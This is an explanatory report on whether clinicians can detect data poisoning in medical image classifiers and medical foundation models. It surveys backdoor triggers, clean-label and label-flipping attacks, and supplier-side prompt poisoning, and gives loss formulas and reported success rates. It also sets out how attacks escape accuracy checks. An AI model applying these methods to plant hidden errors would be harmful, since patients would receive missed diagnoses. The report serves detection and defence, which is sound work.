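# Whether clinicians can detect data poisoning in medical image classifiers

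## What data poisoning is and where a clinician might notice it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model err. In medical imaging, the model is often a classifier, which takes an image such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole and returns a diagnosis. It learns from past images labelled with diagnoses, and an attacker can tamper with the images or the labels. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 lists poisoning among the cyber threats to AI-enabled devices. A law firm's summary, Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, gives the agency's definition as "deliberate injections of inauthentic or maliciously modified data".

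Clinicians might notice data poisoning because they know what the images should show. They also help collect the training images, supply many of the diagnoses, and read the model's results. Whether a clinician would spot the tampering depends largely on what the attacker changed and when the clinician looks.

### How a classifier learns, and how developers score it

To build a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers might gather 10,000 past films, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" from a radiologist's report or a later reading. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, which turns the pixels of a film into a score between 0 and 1. A training program compares that score with the label and adjusts each number slightly to bring the score closer to the label. It repeats this for each film and goes through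 the full set several times.

A network learns to identify pneumonia from labeled images without being given a description of the disease, so it can use any pattern in the pixels that goes along with the label. That pattern might be a white patch in the lower lung or the lettering that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner. Data poisoning exploits this way of learning: if an attacker can make a pattern go along with a label, the model will learn that pattern as readily as it learns the white patch.

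Developers might split the 10,000 films into a training set of 8,000, a validation set of 1,000 and a test set of 1,000. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They leave the test set alone until the end, then use it to estimate how the finished model will do on new patients. *AI driven pre-regulatory validation of PD-L1 analysis in lung cancer*, which describes a pathology tool, also treats the separation of these sets as a security measure and lists poisoning among the things it guards against. Separation gives only partial protection, because if a hospital sends in corrupted films before the split, the corruption can end up in all three sets. A check against poisoning needs a trusted test set, meaning images and labels of known origin that are kept apart from the training data.

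Suppose the test set holds 100 films with pneumonia and 900 without. The classifier flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it catches, is 90%. It clears 810 of the 900, so its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears, is also 90%. Both figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the program reports pneumonia. A lower threshold catches more pneumonia but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen film with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen film without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

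Researchers who study attacks add two more figures. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted, so 80 films out of 8,000 make 1%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test images that the poisoned model classifies as the attacker intended. Say the attacker wants a certain mark on the film to hide pneumonia. Testers put the mark on the 100 pneumonia films, and 85 come back as "no pneumonia": an attack success rate of 85%. (The model would have missed ten of those films anyway, so a figure like this needs the ordinary miss rate beside it.)

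A poisoned model can have a high attack success rate and still keep its 90% sensitivity on the untouched test set, because none of those films carries the mark.

### Kinds of poisoning, and things that resemble it

The mark in that example is a trigger, and the model has learned a backdoor, which is a rule to give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy checks on a validation set tend to miss backdoors, because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

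Backdoors have one practical weakness. According to NIST, they are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the later test data, so somebody has to get the trigger onto the patient's film. But a trigger need not be an added mark. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, imagine a pneumonia classifier that fails for patients of a particular demographic group. The trigger would then be a characteristic of the patients themselves, so nobody would have to add it to their films.

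In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the images slightly and leaves labels that a clinician would agree with. A film showing pneumonia is still labeled "pneumonia", and the faint changes to its pixels cause the harm. NIST considers this a realistic threat because the person who supplies the data often has no control over the labels. It adds that clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples to work.

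In label poisoning, the attacker leaves the images unchanged and alters only the diagnoses, so that a film with an obvious pneumonia enters the training set as normal. NIST notes that ruining a model's overall performance this way may require mislabeling a large share of the data, and damage on that scale usually shows up in the standard performance figures. An attack on a handful of cases needs only a few wrong labels and leaves much less evidence.

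The three kinds overlap. "Backdoor" describes what the model learns, while the other two terms describe what the attacker changed, so an attack can be both clean-label and a backdoor.

Unlike data poisoning, an evasion attack leaves the training data intact, and the attacker instead alters an image shown to the finished model. A 2024 survey, *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, describes a single perturbation that, added to any film, succeeded against pneumonia classifiers of that period more than 80% of the time. Even tiny changes can be effective. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites experiments in which a perturbation of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT and 6.4% on MRI. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about one of 256 grey levels. To a clinician, an evasion attack and a triggered backdoor may look identical, since in both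 cases an altered film gets a wrong answer. They differ in where the evidence is, because an evasion attack leaves none in the training data.

Fabricated images in a patient's record are also a separate problem from data poisoning. An attacker who adds an image with a synthetic fracture to a hospital's archive deceives the next person or system that reads it. This is data poisoning only if the archive is later used to train a model and the attacker intended that.

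Any large collection of images also contains accidental label errors, known as label noise, because radiologists disagree and the software that extracts diagnoses from written reports misreads some of them. A single planted error looks the same as an accidental one. Intent may show only in a pattern across many films, such as errors that all run in one direction or all come from one site. Abtahi and colleagues argue that current quality monitoring in health care catches mislabelling and technical faults but is not built to catch deliberate manipulation.

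### Who could corrupt the data

Abtahi and colleagues regard insiders at a contributing hospital as the most feasible attackers. They list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators, whose ordinary work includes entering images and records into the systems that supply training data. These insiders don't need access to the model's code. A contractor paid by the developer to label images may be unable to change the pixels but chooses the labels the model learns from.

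Outsiders could poison a classifier through public datasets. NIST warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public data used for training. That warning is based on research on data gathered from the internet. A curated hospital collection is presumably harder to poison, but a developer who downloads one still has to take its origins largely on trust.

In federated training, several hospitals build one model without pooling their images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own images and sends only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, to a central server that combines them. A dishonest hospital can corrupt its images or tamper directly with the changes it sends, which NIST classifies separately as model poisoning. In either case, radiologists at the other hospitals cannot inspect its images, because federated training is meant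 to keep them private. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that federated training can make poisoning more likely to spread and harder to trace.

The last candidate is the supplier of a pretrained model. Many developers start from a network that another organisation has trained on a large image collection, then fine-tune it by training it briefly on their own films. According to NIST, researchers have designed backdoors that survive fine-tuning of the network's last layers on clean data. A clinician could therefore examine all 8,000 of the hospital's own training films and find nothing wrong, because the backdoor came with the pretrained model.

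No published account examined here confirms that anyone has poisoned a classifier in clinical use. Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight attack scenarios and describe them as projections, "not documented incidents". Abtahi's employer, Karolinska Institutet, stresses in *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) that their paper does not claim health systems are under attack. Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* covers a session on cyber threats to AI in radiology at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology in Vienna. The session did include a real catastrophe, but it was the 2021 ransomware attack on the Irish health service, which began with a phishing email.

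The lack of recorded cases is only mildly reassuring. A good backdoor produces misses that look like ordinary ones, and a hospital that never checks for poisoning will never report any, so the record would be empty in roughly the same way whether attacks were rare or nobody was looking. Because nobody has timed a clinical poisoning, estimates of how long one would go unnoticed, such as the 6 to 12 months that Abtahi and colleagues give for their radiology scenario, are expert judgement.

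### Four occasions for noticing

*Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* describes how doctors annotate data, supply reference explanations and judge results during the development of diagnostic AI. A clinician could notice signs of data poisoning during any of these tasks, or later in everyday use.

A clinician might first notice poisoning during image curation, when someone decides which films go into the collection and discards those that are blurred or misplaced. A person doing this might spot a crude trigger, such as a bright square in the corner. But software increasingly shares this work. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents a set of tools for it, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Where tools like these sort the films, people may look at fewer of them.

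Clinicians might next notice poisoning when they check labels. Radiologists are good at rereading a film and spotting an obvious pneumonia marked "no pneumonia", so label poisoning is in principle the easiest kind for them to detect, though clean-label poisoning is designed to pass this check.

Once the classifier is in use, the clinician sees its outputs beside the patient's film and is unlikely to miss a confident "no pneumonia" when the lung is obviously white. But the error alone gives little reason to suspect an attack, because the example classifier misses ten in every hundred pneumonias even when it hasn't been poisoned.

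Some systems also show an explanation map, a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the output, commonly made with Grad-CAM. If the map highlights the corner of the film and not the lungs, a clinician may well ask why. The cause could be a trigger, or it could be the scanner's lettering, which a model trained on unpoisoned data can also learn to rely on.

Poisoned data is much easier to deal with if someone finds it before training. If a corrupted film turns up during curation, it only has to be deleted. According to Behrends's report, the Salerno radiologist Renato Cuocolo told the Vienna congress that nobody can simply cut poisoned data out of a trained model. The developers have to retrain the model from scratch and validate it again.

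### A visible change is not a caught attack

Catching data poisoning requires much more of a clinician than being able to see the change it makes. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study that illustrates the gap, in which 17 radiologists read 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed without being told that some images were synthetic. Once they knew, they told real from fake with a mean accuracy of 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing, so many of the clues were visible to readers who had a reason to look. The percentages don't carry over to poisoning, because the fake X-rays were wholly synthetic rather than subtly poisoned, but the effect of the warning probably does.

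A clinician also has to come across a poisoned film. Suppose 250 films in a training set of a million are corrupted, as in one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical cases, and a radiologist who can spot any tampering reviews 1,000 films drawn at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one corrupted film is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1000, or about 22%. If the training set had 10,000 films instead, the sample would contain about 25 of the 250 corrupted films, which would be very hard to miss. After finding one, the radiologist must still suspect something worse than a scanning artefact and report it to someone who will follow it up.

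A trigger too faint for anyone to see might still cause a run of missed pneumonias on images from a single scanner, and someone might notice the pattern by counting the misses.

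## How altered training images plant a hidden error

Suppose an attacker can change 80 of the 8,000 films used to train the pneumonia classifier. The attacker picks 80 that show pneumonia, stamps a small white square in the corner of each, and relabels them "no pneumonia". The developers, unaware of this, train the model as usual. The model learns a backdoor, which makes it label almost any film with the square "no pneumonia".

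*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows much the same procedure, with a 3 × 3 white square added to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. Each model is then tested on untouched images and again on images with the square. The second test leaves out images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because correct classifications of those images would inflate the attack success rate.

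### Why the network learns the mark

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the labels. The usual loss for a single film is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the film's label. If the label is "no pneumonia", the loss is 0.05 when the model gives that label a probability of 95% and 3.0 when it gives 5%.

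When some of the films carry a trigger, the total has two parts. Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, write it in a form that simplifies to this:

Total loss = λ₁ × (sum over clean films of L(f(x), y)) + λ₂ × (sum over poisoned films of L(f(B(x)), t))

Here x is a film, y is its correct label, f is the model and L is the cross-entropy. B is the operation that adds the trigger, so B(x) is the film with the white square, and t is the attacker's chosen label. The first sum is small when the model classifies clean films correctly, and the second is small when it assigns the label t to films with the trigger. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two sums. Someone who only contributes data can't change these weights, because an ordinary training program treats all films alike and both weights are 1. A supplier who trains the model can raise λ₂ and implant the backdoor with fewer altered films.

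Even when all films are weighted equally, a few poisoned ones can account for a large share of the loss. Suppose the network is partway through training and gives each film a 95% probability of the diagnosis that the lungs really show. Each of the 7,920 clean films then has a loss of about 0.05, for a total of about 406. Each of the 80 poisoned films has a loss of about 3.0, because the network gives its false label a probability of only 5%, and together they add about 240. The poisoned films are 1% of the set but produce 37% of the total loss.

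The network can bring those 80 losses down by learning that a white square means "no pneumonia". This doesn't affect its scores on clean films, since none of them has the square. Memorizing 80 separate pairs of lungs would take many adjustments, and each one could worsen the scores of similar clean films. Training changes the model's numbers in whatever direction reduces the loss, and the same change reduces it for all 80 altered films. The square therefore becomes a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the disease.

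### Why the ordinary test misses it

In simplified form, the network adds up evidence for pneumonia, and a total of +3 corresponds to a 95% probability. The backdoor adds one more item to the sum, worth −8 when the square is present and 0 when it isn't. If someone adds the square to a film that scored +3, the score falls to −5 and the probability of pneumonia drops below 1%. The developers' test films have no square, so the extra item is always 0 and doesn't change their scores.

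A real network uses the same numbers for many patterns, so learning a new rule can disturb old ones. An attacker who poisons too many images can therefore lower the network's accuracy on clean ones. In one of Hanif and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean images was 90.8% without poisoning. It did not fall when 5% of the training images were poisoned, but it fell to 84.7% when 30% were.

### The early demonstration on chest X-rays

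*Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of this kind of poisoning in radiology. The researchers used a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with each image labeled for the presence or absence of 14 diseases. Their trigger was a square of black pixels, between 1 × 1 and 4 × 4. They added it to 40% of the training images and changed the labels on those images to mark one target disease as present and the other 13 as absent. They then trained DenseNet-121, a standard network at the time, four times from different random starting points.

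A film can show several diseases at once, so they needed more than one measure of success. All of their AUROC figures pool the scores for the 14 diseases:

- AUROC-NN ("normal image, normal label") compares the model's scores on clean films with the true diagnoses. It is the figure that an unsuspecting developer would see.
- AUROC-TT ("triggered image, triggered label") compares the scores on triggered films with the attacker's labels. A high value means that the model has learned the backdoor.
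- AUROC-TN ("triggered image, normal label") compares the scores on triggered films with the true diagnoses. The attacker wants this one low.

They also calculated an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered films from patients without the target disease for which the model gave that disease a probability of at least 60%. A stricter version used a threshold of 90%.

With the 3 × 3 trigger, AUROC-TT reached 1.00 and the attack success rate was 99.9% at the 60% threshold. AUROC-NN was 0.85, the same as for a model trained on clean data, so the developer would have seen nothing wrong. The trigger also worked when its position varied from film to film, with a success rate of at least 96% at the same threshold, so checking one corner of each film would not be enough to find it.

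Each of these values is the model's best from any epoch, or full pass through the training data. By the same standard, a model trained without triggers had an "attack success rate" of 57% at the 60% threshold and an AUROC-TT of 0.85, so the baseline for the perfect 1.00 is 0.85 rather than the 0.5 of random guessing. The 3 × 3 trigger still worked in its worst epoch, with a success rate of 99.4% at the 60% threshold, though only 67% at the 90% threshold. The evidence for the single-pixel trigger is weaker because, although its best success rate was 100%, in at least one epoch the model recognized the true diseases as well on triggered films as on clean ones.

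Poisoning 40% of the films is also excessive. Anyone who counted the labels would find it odd that at least two films in five had the same single diagnosis, whether or not they could see a 3 × 3 square.

One further result bears on everyday use. Nwadike and colleagues mixed triggered films into the test set and measured the overall AUROC. With one triggered film in 1,000, the best value was still 0.85. With one in ten it was 0.76, and with one in two it was 0.66. An attacker who uses the trigger sparingly leaves the model's overall performance looking normal, and a hospital that tracks only this figure would notice only heavy use. (The same paper found that Grad-CAM maps shifted towards the trigger.)

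### What different triggers do to a picture

A black or white square is the simplest trigger to understand and probably the easiest to see. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey alternatives, including faint patterns spread over the whole image, changes to its frequencies, slight geometric distortions and natural features such as glasses. Some attacks generate a different trigger for every image, so there is no single mark to look for.

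A patch replaces only a few pixels. A blended trigger lays a second picture faintly over the whole image. Noise makes some pixels across the image slightly brighter and others slightly darker, without forming a recognizable shape. A warp moves pixels around, as if the image were printed on rubber and gently stretched.

A frequency trigger alters some of the waves, broad and fine, that add up to form an image. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The phases carry most of the layout, such as the edge of a rib or the border of a mole, while the amplitudes have more to do with overall brightness and contrast. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, mixed some of the amplitudes from an unrelated everyday photograph into those of a medical image's broadest waves. They did not change the phases, so every structure stayed where it was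 and only the general look of the image changed.

They compared this trigger with three older ones on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic categories. The poisoning rate was 10%, and the attacker's chosen answer was actinic keratosis, a rough patch of skin caused by sun damage.

| Trigger | Change to the picture | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
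| None | None | 86.15% | – |
| Patch | A white 6 × 6 square | 86.07% | 99.85% |
| Blend | A second picture laid over the first at 15% strength | 85.93% | 99.92% |
| Warp | A slight bending of the whole image | 85.33% | 99.35% |
| Frequency | A shift in brightness and contrast, with outlines kept | 85.43% | 99.53% |

The images measured 224 × 224 pixels, so the patch covered only 0.07% of each one, yet it worked almost every time. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 0.8 percentage points, or about eight extra errors in 1,000 images, and accuracy already varied by about half a percentage point between repeated runs. The four triggers worked almost equally well, so an attacker can choose whichever is hardest to see. Feng and colleagues class the patch and the blend as visible and the other two as invisible, based on their own side-by-side comparisons.

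The frequency trigger produced abnormal shading on CT scans when it mixed in more than 20% of the photograph's amplitudes. The backdoor was also hard to confine to one trigger. In a version trained without special precautions, other everyday photographs set it off 83% of the time. Adding training images that combined those other photographs with correct labels reduced this to 7%. A careless attacker might therefore plant a backdoor that goes off by accident, perhaps on films from a scanner with unusual contrast, and a cluster of strange errors from that scanner could reveal it.

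Crude triggers are also somewhat harder to notice in medical images. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, point out that ordinary chest X-rays and endoscopy pictures already contain patches that look just like the triggers in the research literature. Radiologists routinely see letters, markers and bits of equipment on films, so a white square stands out less there than it would on a photograph of a dog.

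*Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, tested a patch, a smooth warp and a frequency trigger on NIH chest X-rays. All three could be planted in the models while overall performance stayed high.

### When the labels are correct

The attacks described so far usually leave a wrong label for a radiologist to catch, and clean-label poisoning doesn't.

The attack works because images that look the same to a person can differ greatly inside the network. The network converts each image into a representation, a list of numbers that its last layer uses to compute a diagnosis. Images that look alike usually have similar representations, but an attacker who knows the network can find tiny pixel changes that move an image's representation a long way without visibly changing the image.

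Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, expressed this as a search for an image x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

In this formula, f(x) is the representation of x, and the double bars measure distance. The target t is the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and b is a harmless starting image from another class. The first term pulls the representation of x towards that of t. The second keeps the pixels of x close to those of b, and β sets how strictly.

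In the pneumonia example, t would be a particular patient's film showing pneumonia, and b would be a film of healthy lungs. The poisoned film x looks like healthy lungs, and any radiologist would agree with its label of "no pneumonia". But the network places it very close to the film showing pneumonia. Training moves the boundary between the two diagnoses until the poisoned film is on the "no pneumonia" side, which puts the patient's film on that side too.

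Shafahi and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of dogs and fish. They retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, using 900 photographs of each animal plus one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target image, and the model always misclassified the target. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

The attack achieved a perfect score partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. The attack became much harder when the researchers retrained the whole network, because the earlier layers also changed and moved the representation of the poisoned image back among images of its own class. With about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint trace of the target blended in, the attack succeeded at most 60%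 of the time. Medical developers often fine-tune a pretrained network on a small set of images, which is closer to the first setup, where the attack is easier.

This kind of attack needs no trigger and leaves the patient's X-ray unaltered. But the attacker must have that X-ray, or a very similar one, before training starts, so he can't target a patient who hasn't had an X-ray yet.

A clean-label backdoor doesn't have that restriction. The attacker adds a trigger only to images that already belong to the chosen class, so every label stays correct and the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. If the class is "no pneumonia", the attacker marks healthy films, and can later put the same mark on a film with pneumonia so that the network classifies it as "no pneumonia". But the network can already predict the label from the healthy lungs, so training does little to teach it the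 mark. NIST notes that such attacks have typically needed more poisoned images, and this is presumably why. *Checkerboard* (2026) suggests that this advantage to defenders is shrinking. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs, adding a fixed pattern to 20 correctly labeled images (0.04% of the training set) gave an attack success rate of up to 95.72%, and designing the pattern didn't require training a substitute model first. The results may be different for medical images.

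### Backdoors in medical foundation models

The pretrained networks that developers adapt are now often foundation models, which are large networks trained on vast collections of images and text. Four appear repeatedly in this research: MedCLIP for chest X-rays, BioMedCLIP for medical images in general, and PLIP and QuiltNet for pathology slides. Each model converts an image into a list of numbers, and does the same for a phrase such as "a histopathology image of tumour". To classify an image, the model compares the image's numbers with those of the phrase for each possible diagnosis and picks the closest match.

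In prompt learning, the developer replaces most of the phrase with a short series of adjustable numbers, called a prompt, and tunes it on a few labeled images without changing the foundation model. This takes little computing power and suits hospitals with little data. It might also seem to protect them, since an attacker has few images and numbers to work with.

Hanif and colleagues showed in 2024 that it doesn't. Their attack, BAPLe, uses the two-part loss but keeps the foundation model frozen. Training adjusts only the prompt and a pattern of faint noise that serves as the trigger, so the two adapt to each other, which isn't possible when the trigger is a fixed white square.

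In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on all four models and six datasets, three of chest X-rays and three of pathology images. They used 32 training images per class and a stated poisoning rate of 5%. They limited the noise to 8/255, so no pixel value could change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), or about 3% of the full range. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to red, green and blue.

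| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, after attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID (chest X-rays) | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 (chest X-rays) | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC (chest X-rays) | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |
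| PLIP | Kather (bowel cancer tissue) | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% |
| PLIP | PanNuke (cell nuclei) | 81.1% | 83.4% | 96.4% |
| PLIP | DigestPath (digestive tumours) | 92.0% | 90.2% | 96.8% |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 89.9% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 82.9% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% |

The attack success rate was above 95% in ten of the twelve combinations. A fixed patch was far less reliable under the same conditions, with success rates from 15% to 100%. Clean accuracy stayed within about three points of the unpoisoned figure or rose, except for MedCLIP on MIMIC, where it fell by 11 points. The unpoisoned figures come from the 2024 paper and the attacked ones from the new runs, so small differences mean little. A hospital that received only the poisoned prompt might miss even the 11-point fall, because 47% on a hard task looks like the result of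 a weak model without the 58.5% for comparison. Several of these models are too inaccurate for clinical use anyway, and avoiding a visible drop in accuracy is a low bar when a model is right only 37% of the time.

Besides noise limited to 8/255, the trigger in both papers includes a 24 × 24 pixel patch in the bottom-left corner of each poisoned image, which a person could well see. When Hanif and colleagues tested PLIP on the bowel cancer images, the patch alone succeeded 82.8% of the time, the noise alone 93.7%, and both together 99.9%. An attacker could therefore leave out the patch and keep most of the effect. They also varied the strength of the noise with the patch in place. Noise of 2 grey levels added nothing to the patch, 4 helped a little, and 8 helped a lot, so in that setup an attacker couldn't make the noise much fainter without losing most of its benefit. Both papers call noise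 of 8 levels imperceptible, but neither reports asking a radiologist or pathologist to look for it.

Khan and colleagues also found that the backdoor could work on a model it wasn't made for. When they used a prompt and trigger made for MedCLIP on BioMedCLIP, the success rate was less than 10 percentage points lower than for an attack made specifically for BioMedCLIP. An attack made for BioMedCLIP was much less effective on MedCLIP. They also propose a way to repair an infected prompt.

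The main obstacle to detection in this work is that the service provider may do the poisoning. In one scenario that Khan and colleagues describe, a hospital sends a few correctly labeled images to a provider, who adds the trigger and sends back a finished prompt. With 32 images for each of the nine classes in the bowel cancer task, the hospital would send 288 images. A pathologist could check them all in an afternoon but would find nothing wrong, because the poisoned copies exist only on the provider's computers.

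An attacker at the supplier can also change the training itself. Jin and colleagues attacked MedCLIP by mismatching just 0.05% of the images and texts and rewriting the loss to push the representations of clean and poisoned images apart. The attack had a 99% success rate. An attacker who can only add bad images to a dataset should not expect the same result from so few.

### What the attacker still has to do

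All of the backdoor experiments assume that the attacker can also mark the later patient's image, and Khan and colleagues state this explicitly. The researchers added the trigger to the test files by computer. In a hospital, someone would have to alter the image between the scanner and the classifier, or get a physical marker into the picture. Abbasi and colleagues report that physical triggers such as stickers and sunglasses can work well on ordinary photographs, but are sensitive to placement, viewing angle and image quality. A pattern of 8 grey levels would presumably be much harder than a black square to reproduce with a physical object.

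A random outsider is unlikely to use a backdoor, but a dishonest clinic could, because it takes its own films and can mark any of them before the classifier processes it. Nwadike and colleagues point to fraud as a motive, for instance by practitioners whose payments depend on the diagnoses they report.

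## Poisoning through wrong labels on unaltered images

Label poisoning doesn't alter the images, so a radiologist who searches the pixels for tampering will find nothing. To catch a false label from the image itself, the radiologist has to read the image again and compare the diagnosis with the label.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) showed that false labels alone can plant a backdoor, with a feature already present in the images as the trigger. Companies have widely regarded outsourced labelling as safe from backdoors because the labellers can't alter the images.

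### Hiding pneumonia in one group of patients

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested whether false labels could make a classifier miss pneumonia in one group of patients while still working for everyone else. They used 26,684 frontal chest X-rays from a pneumonia detection challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In each experiment they changed pneumonia labels to "no finding" in one group, such as women or patients aged 0–20. They tested 17 groups defined by sex, age or both, and flipped 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the group's pneumonia labels. At each setting they trained DenseNet-121 on five different splits of the data, each with about 18,500 training X-rays, and did not change the test labels.

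Their main measure was the miss rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model clears. To compare groups, they fitted a curve to the gap between the group's miss rate and the miss rate for all patients:

gap = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr))

Here r is the share of the group's pneumonia labels that the researchers flipped, α is a constant, and ν is the group's vulnerability. A larger ν means that the group fares worse, relative to everyone, as r increases. The researchers also tested the models on two outside collections, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital.

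| Group attacked | Share of training films | ν on RSNA | ν on CheXpert | ν on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 56% | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Ages 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 | – | – |
| Ages 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Ages 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Ages 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The outside collections contain no children, so they can't show whether the youngest group is harmed there too. Kulkarni and colleagues excluded patients over 80, who made up only 1% of the training films. In two other network designs, ages 0–20 were still the most vulnerable and ages 40–60 the least, but the ranking of the sexes changed, with men more vulnerable than women in both.

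Flipping 75% of the pneumonia labels for women or for patients aged 0–20 significantly raised that group's miss rate. Neither overall performance nor the group's own AUROC changed significantly, so a developer who watched only AUROC would have missed the attack. With only five models per setting, though, the tests could have failed to detect a modest change. Comparing groups might not have helped much either. The youngest group's miss rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall figure when half of its labels were flipped, and 5 points above it when 75% were flipped. Neither difference was statistically significant.

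The link between vulnerability and group size is less clear. On two alternative scores, smaller groups were much more vulnerable, with rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). On the score in the table, the correlation was 0.34 and not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Kulkarni and colleagues preferred that score because it also captures harm to groups the attacker didn't target. Results for small groups were also erratic. Boys and young men up to 20 made up 3% of the training films and had a ν of 3.16, while girls and young women the same age made up 2% and had a ν of −0.18.

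The paper calls these attacks "undetectable", but its experiments included no rereading of the films and no defence. Counting the labels in each patient group might have exposed the heavier attacks. Flipping 75% of the women's pneumonia labels cuts their recorded rate of pneumonia to a quarter of what it was. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that lung opacity appears in 49.5% of both men and women in CheXpert, so a drop that large in one sex would be obvious. Attacks on an age group are harder to detect this way because disease rates vary with age, and flipping 5% or 10% of the labels in a small group would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The check also requires each patient's age and sex, which many datasets leave out.

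### When false labels stay confined to a group

Later work suggests that some groups are easier to harm because a network can more easily identify them from the images. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy and compared ten models trained on those labels with ten trained on the originals. The researchers repeated this for several datasets and patient characteristics, and used AUROC to measure how well a network could distinguish the groups using only the images. Where the AUROC was below 0.9, the false labels did no statistically significant damage. As it rose, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy.

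If a network can distinguish women's films from men's, it can learn a separate, false rule for the women. Otherwise it has to apply one rule to both, and the men's correct labels keep that rule roughly right. The ability to distinguish groups may also explain why patients aged 0–20 were so vulnerable, since a small child's chest looks quite unlike an adult's.

*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tried to remove the distinction by stripping information about the patient's sex from the representations that a foundation model computes from CT scans. It then flipped between 0% and 100% of one sex's lung cancer labels at random. A measure of unfairness between the sexes rose close to 1 with the original representations but never exceeded 0.046 with the stripped ones. A model that had become equally bad for both sexes would also show low unfairness, so the figure doesn't establish that the diagnoses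 stayed accurate.

### Accidental errors as cover

Large chest X-ray collections usually get their labels from software that reads the radiologists' reports, and the software makes mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show an X-ray that the software labelled as pneumonia even though the report concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

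Two radiologists reviewed 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and rejected between 41% and 51% of the labels. For films labelled as pneumonia, the two radiologists rejected 55% and 60% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and 65% and 85% in CheXpert. Each sample had 20 films for each of six labels, so badly labelled diagnoses counted as much as well-labelled ones, and these percentages are not error rates for the whole collections. But the radiologists rejected so many pneumonia labels that a deliberately false one could go unnoticed among them.

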